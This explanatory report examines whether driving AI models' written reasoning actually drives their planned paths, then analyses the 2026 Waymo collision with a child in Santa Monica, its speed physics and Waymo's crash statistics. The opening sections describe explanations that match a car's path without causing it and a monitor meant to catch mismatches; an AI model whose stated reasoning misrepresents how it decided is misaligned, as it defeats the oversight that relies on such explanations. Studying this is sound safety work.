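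The simplest test compared each model's stated direction with its path, without editing the stated decision. When Alpamayo 1.5's output described a move left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This may partly be an artefact of checking only the endpoint, because a car that nudges around a truck as described and then returns to the middle of its lane would not count as a match. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, yet rewriting the stated decision hardly changed the path. An explanation can therefore match the path almost every time without causing it.

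This makes NVIDIA's reward for agreement harder to interpret. In its experiments with a small Alpamayo-R1, rewarding only good explanations raised their quality from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of explanations that matched the path fell from 62% to 53%. Adding the reward for agreement raised the match to 85%. A model could earn that reward either by using the text to guide the path or by deriving both more carefully from the images. There is some evidence that the text gained influence, since Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, responds more to changed decisions than the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which was not.

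*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decided. When people evaluated a leading driving model, better reasoning did not consistently go with better paths. The paper's training method made explanations 4% more faithful than existing alignment methods did, and 18% more faithful than training on path errors alone. The criticism comes partly from an insider, since Pavone also co-wrote NVIDIA's description of Alpamayo 2 Edge.

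*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines how to check, while the car is driving, whether its explanation matches its planned path. This is difficult because the explanation refers to things in the scene, such as a van to yield to, while the path is a list of coordinates. A monitor that makes this comparison could catch a car that announces a stop but keeps going, though it would miss cases where the explanation and path agree but are both wrong.

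A weak link between the written reasoning and the driving plan can be good for safety. If the written reasoning describes the road as clear but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should ignore the reasoning. But the weak link also makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence of why the car acted as it did. After a crash, a log entry reading "slowing for the pedestrian" would not prove that the pedestrian affected the plan, and correcting faulty reasoning might not change how the car drives.

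### Russell's forecast of 2022

In 2022 Russell thought AI would likely turn from end-to-end deep learning back to modular systems within a decade. Their parts would exchange representations with a definite meaning, built on logic and probability theory, and deep learning would mainly connect them to raw sensor data. He named Waymo as an example of this approach. His reasons included the fragility of deep networks, the chance that this fragility would cause flagship projects such as self-driving cars to fail, and the advantage of being able to inspect a system's knowledge.

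Companies have gone the other way in how they train their systems. Tesla switched to an end-to-end model in 2024. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described Alpamayo as trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out", according to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026). Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's commercial cars now run on a model trained end to end, as do Tesla's and those of the British developer Wayve. Waymo dismisses the industry's earlier collection of specialised modules as "modular spaghetti". The example Russell used has moved away from his forecast without failing.

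Russell was closer to right about what the systems contain. Waymo rejects pure end-to-end driving as a black box, largely for the reason he gave, and keeps explicit objects and road features so that software can check the paths. NVIDIA keeps a complete classical system as a backup. Alpamayo 2 Super can also output decisions such as "yield" for a modular planner to use. Russell had added that modular representations could be learned from data instead of made by hand, which describes Waymo's object lists fairly well.

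He also argued that a system needs prior knowledge to generalise from a few examples. The companies evidently agree, since they put vision-language models in their cars. But those models get their knowledge from more deep learning, on text and images from outside driving, and not from logic. His decade runs until 2032. So far, a single trained network does the driving, and the modules remain mainly as outputs to check and as backups.

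### When the emergency is new as well as sudden

The best argument for pairing the two kinds of model is mainly that the slow one can train the fast one. A large teacher model can spend minutes on a recording, work out that the hand signal or the smoke was what mattered, and teach that to a student model that reacts in milliseconds. AlphaGo Zero's network gained much of its strength in the same way, from searches it ran during training. On this view, the slow model's latency hardly matters, because most of its reasoning is done before the car starts driving. Any slow reasoning that remains on board handles scenes that unfold over several seconds. Waymo's record suggests that the combination can be very safe.

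But a fast student model learns only from the scenes its teacher was shown. If a kind of hazard was missing from the training and appears 25 metres ahead, the fast model has not learned how to respond to it, and the slow model on board answers too late for the car to brake in time. The car then depends on how the fast model interprets the unfamiliar shape, and on a check that can reject a path only if the sensors have detected something in the way.

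## The Waymo collision with a child in Santa Monica, 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl who was running across a street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo says that the software detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind an SUV and that the car braked hard. Since then, people have argued mainly about how fast the car was going before she appeared.

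NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, gives the fullest account. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. It turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h) past a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane. It was daylight and the road was dry. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

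The NTSB gives no impact speed. The figure of "under 6 mph" (10 km/h) comes from Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), published within days of the collision.

The car stopped in its lane almost immediately and stayed there. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Koopman had recommended a similar sequence after the Cruise collision, in which the robotaxi pulled over without waiting for human instructions.

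### A double-parked SUV or a queue

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation on 28 January, describes the child running from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. But NTSB places the SUV in a line of traffic at a stop sign. Waymo's crash report to the government also puts it in a travel lane, according to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

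NTSB's version is probably more reliable, because its investigators had video from the car and from a school surveillance camera. In both versions, a tall vehicle hid the girl. But a double-parked car outside a school is an obvious sign that someone may be getting out, while a car queuing at a stop sign looks like ordinary traffic. If NTSB is right, a driver would have had less warning from the vehicles and would have had to rely more on the time and place.

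Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. NTSB was still investigating all aspects of the crash when it released its preliminary report on 3 March, and had not determined a probable cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report from November, mentions NHTSA's investigation of the collision but gives no result.

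### What two miles per hour would have changed

The two speeds are enough to estimate what a slower approach would have achieved, even though the braking distance and the deceleration are unknown. With constant braking, the square of the speed falls by a fixed amount over a given distance. Here that amount is 17² − 6² = 253, so for an approach speed v₀ in mph the impact speed is

v = √(v₀² − 253)

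| Approach speed | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19.3 mph |
| 20 mph | 12.1 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | 1.7 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops short |

The car would have avoided contact if it had approached at less than about 15.9 mph, because braking off the last few miles per hour takes so little distance. If it braked at 7 m/s², it slowed from 17 to 6 mph over about 3.6 metres, and from 15 mph it would have stopped with 40 centimetres to spare.

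The threshold is approximate because Waymo rounded both speeds. An approach speed of 16.5 or 17.5 mph, instead of 17, would move it to 15.4 or 16.4 mph. The formula also assumes that the brakes act at full strength from the start and that braking begins at the same point on the road whatever the car's speed. A slower car would have begun to brake farther from the girl, because it covers less ground while responding.

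The girl came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path. At 16 mph the car would have taken about 0.2 seconds longer to cover the same 3.6 metres. At a running speed of 3 m/s, she would have gone another 60 centimetres in that time, perhaps enough for a near miss. But the formula applies to a slower car at the same spot, and a car that had driven more slowly all the way from the corner would have been somewhere else when she stepped out.

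The posted limits complicate both sides' arguments about the 15.9 mph threshold. The car was travelling 8 mph under the school zone's 25 mph limit when it hit the girl, but it had left a stretch with a 15 mph limit only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before, but the evidence doesn't establish this. If the car left the slower stretch at exactly 15 mph, accelerating at about 1.3 m/s² would have brought it to 17 mph before the girl appeared, assuming half a second between her appearance and the start of braking. That is ordinary acceleration for a car that has just turned a corner. NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the 15 mph stretch, although the car's logs should contain it.

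### The attentive driver at 14 mph

Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph (23 km/h). An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

The model appears to be NIEON, in which the simulated person starts from the automated car's position and speed, so both approach at 17 mph and only the response differs. Waymo's statement doesn't include the simulated response time. If both brake at 7 m/s², the person would hit the girl at 14 mph after starting to brake about 2.3 metres later than the car, a delay of 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. A computer could plausibly respond that much faster than an alert person.

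The comparison leaves out that a human driver might have approached more slowly. Under the same assumptions, a person who reacted 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo car but had already slowed to just under 12 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. In this collision, the computer's faster reaction had about the same effect as approaching 4 mph slower, so a driver who had slowed by 6 mph for the school would have done better than the robotaxi.

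Outsiders can't check the 14 mph figure. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, calls on Waymo to release its video, partly to show what the child was doing before emerging.

### Fast reaction or due caution

Waymo has a good case that the car responded well once there was something to respond to. Police told Axios that the girl crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard (*Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026). The car was well below the speed limit where it hit her, braked early enough to lose almost two-thirds of its speed, and did nothing afterwards to make the injury worse. A human driver in the same place at the same speed would very probably have hurt her more.

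NHTSA is investigating whether the car used "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians. It is also examining how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones, compliance with speed limits, and the response after impact.

Koopman makes the critics' fullest argument in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* He says that a child appearing from behind a stopped vehicle at drop-off time is not unusual, and that a careful and competent driver adjusts to such risks before anyone is visible. A model that starts at the moment of conflict cannot measure that adjustment. He told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, and that a careful driver might have taken another route. The critics can also point to NTSB's later report that the car had just let a passenger out in front of the school,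 so its software had plenty of information about where it was.

Koopman's description of a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit, which he contrasts with a careful human, fits this case badly because the car was traveling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone. It may have been driving slowly because of the school, but it may equally have been accelerating after the turn and would have reached 25 mph a few seconds later. The two explanations have opposite implications for Waymo's planner, and the published evidence doesn't show which is right.

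NHTSA asked Waymo for the car's planned paths and an explanation of its decisions. It also asked how Waymo sets speeds in school zones and how its cars detect children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers.

### Slowing for someone who may not be there

An emergency brake can trigger only after the child appears. To slow down earlier, the car has to represent people its sensors have not detected. A planner can do this by assuming that a pedestrian might be in the hidden space behind each vehicle and predicting what would happen if one ran out.

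The most cautious approach assumes that someone will always emerge from a hidden area. A method that Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer published in 2018 checks a planned path against every position and speed a hidden road user could have. This works when the danger is a car coming out of a side road, since the driver can slow until the view opens up, but it is too strict beside a line of stopped cars. Suppose a robotaxi passes one metre from an SUV and a child runs out at 3 m/s. The child reaches the robotaxi's path a third of a second after coming into view. If the robotaxi needs half a second to respond, no speed above zero rules out a collision, because the child might emerge just in front of the bumper.

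So the planner has to weigh probabilities. Passing a 30-metre queue at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about 1.6 seconds longer. Suppose that each second of delay counts as 1, hitting a child counts as 10,000, and the lower speed would prevent the collision. Slowing down is worthwhile if the chance of a child running out at the critical moment is more than about one in 6,000. On an ordinary street at midday the chance is surely far lower, and the car should keep its speed. Outside a school at 8:30 on a Friday it might well be higher. These numbers are invented, but the decision depends on context because the cars in the queue can look the same in both places.

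Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues built a controller along these lines in 2021. It uses the visible cars and pedestrians to estimate how likely someone is to emerge from each hidden area, and lowers the car's speed accordingly. In simulations with randomly placed parked cars and mostly hidden pedestrians, it was safer and more comfortable than several ordinary driving styles. But the researchers chose how often the simulated pedestrians ran out. Nobody knows that rate precisely for a real street, and a planner that overestimates it will drive too slowly past parked vehicles.

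A fixed rule can also guard against a hazard in advance if the people who write it foresee the hazard. A 15-mph limit outside a school is such a rule, and by the calculation above, a car obeying it at the point of impact would have stopped short of the child. But the limit ended at a sign, and the queue of parents continued past it. A planner that estimated the risk from the scene would have had no reason to speed up after the sign.

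### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's defenders can also point to its very good overall record. Its published data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The company compares its number of crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
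|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

The first two pairs of counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation on Waymo's counts that treats the benchmark as exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in the comparison itself. Chance does not explain the difference, because even at the end of the interval least favorable to Waymo, its cars injured pedestrians in less than a sixth as many crashes as expected from the benchmark.

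The Santa Monica collision should count as one of the seven pedestrian crashes under Waymo's criteria. The benchmark of 93 includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so Waymo's lower count does not show that a careful driver would have hit the girl. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. It has also driven too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

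The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo raises the human figure for injuries to account for unreported crashes, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. The comparison adjusts for location but not for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. In Los Angeles County, which includes Santa Monica, the reduction in injury crashes is 65%, the smallest of the five areas.

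The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers according to Smart Cities Dive, a reduction of 68%. A Poisson calculation on the 64 crashes gives an interval of 60 to 76% for the reduction. Results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall reduction in injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

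This supports Waymo's case from outside the company, though Waymo quotes the institute's research chief under the heading "Safety Research Partners". The result also depends on which crashes the researchers judged people would report. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to be hurt. That can't explain the pedestrian figures, because an empty car hurts a pedestrian as badly as a full one. IIHS's main criticism is of the federal data. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for its competitors.

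Raw crash counts, by contrast, can overstate the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in the county rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, as the company put more cars on the road. Of the 186 crashes reported in 2026 by early October, 82 happened while the Waymo car was stopped.

None of these totals separates school streets from other streets, so the cars could perform well on average and still perform badly near schools. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after Waymo said every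 car had the fix. Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.
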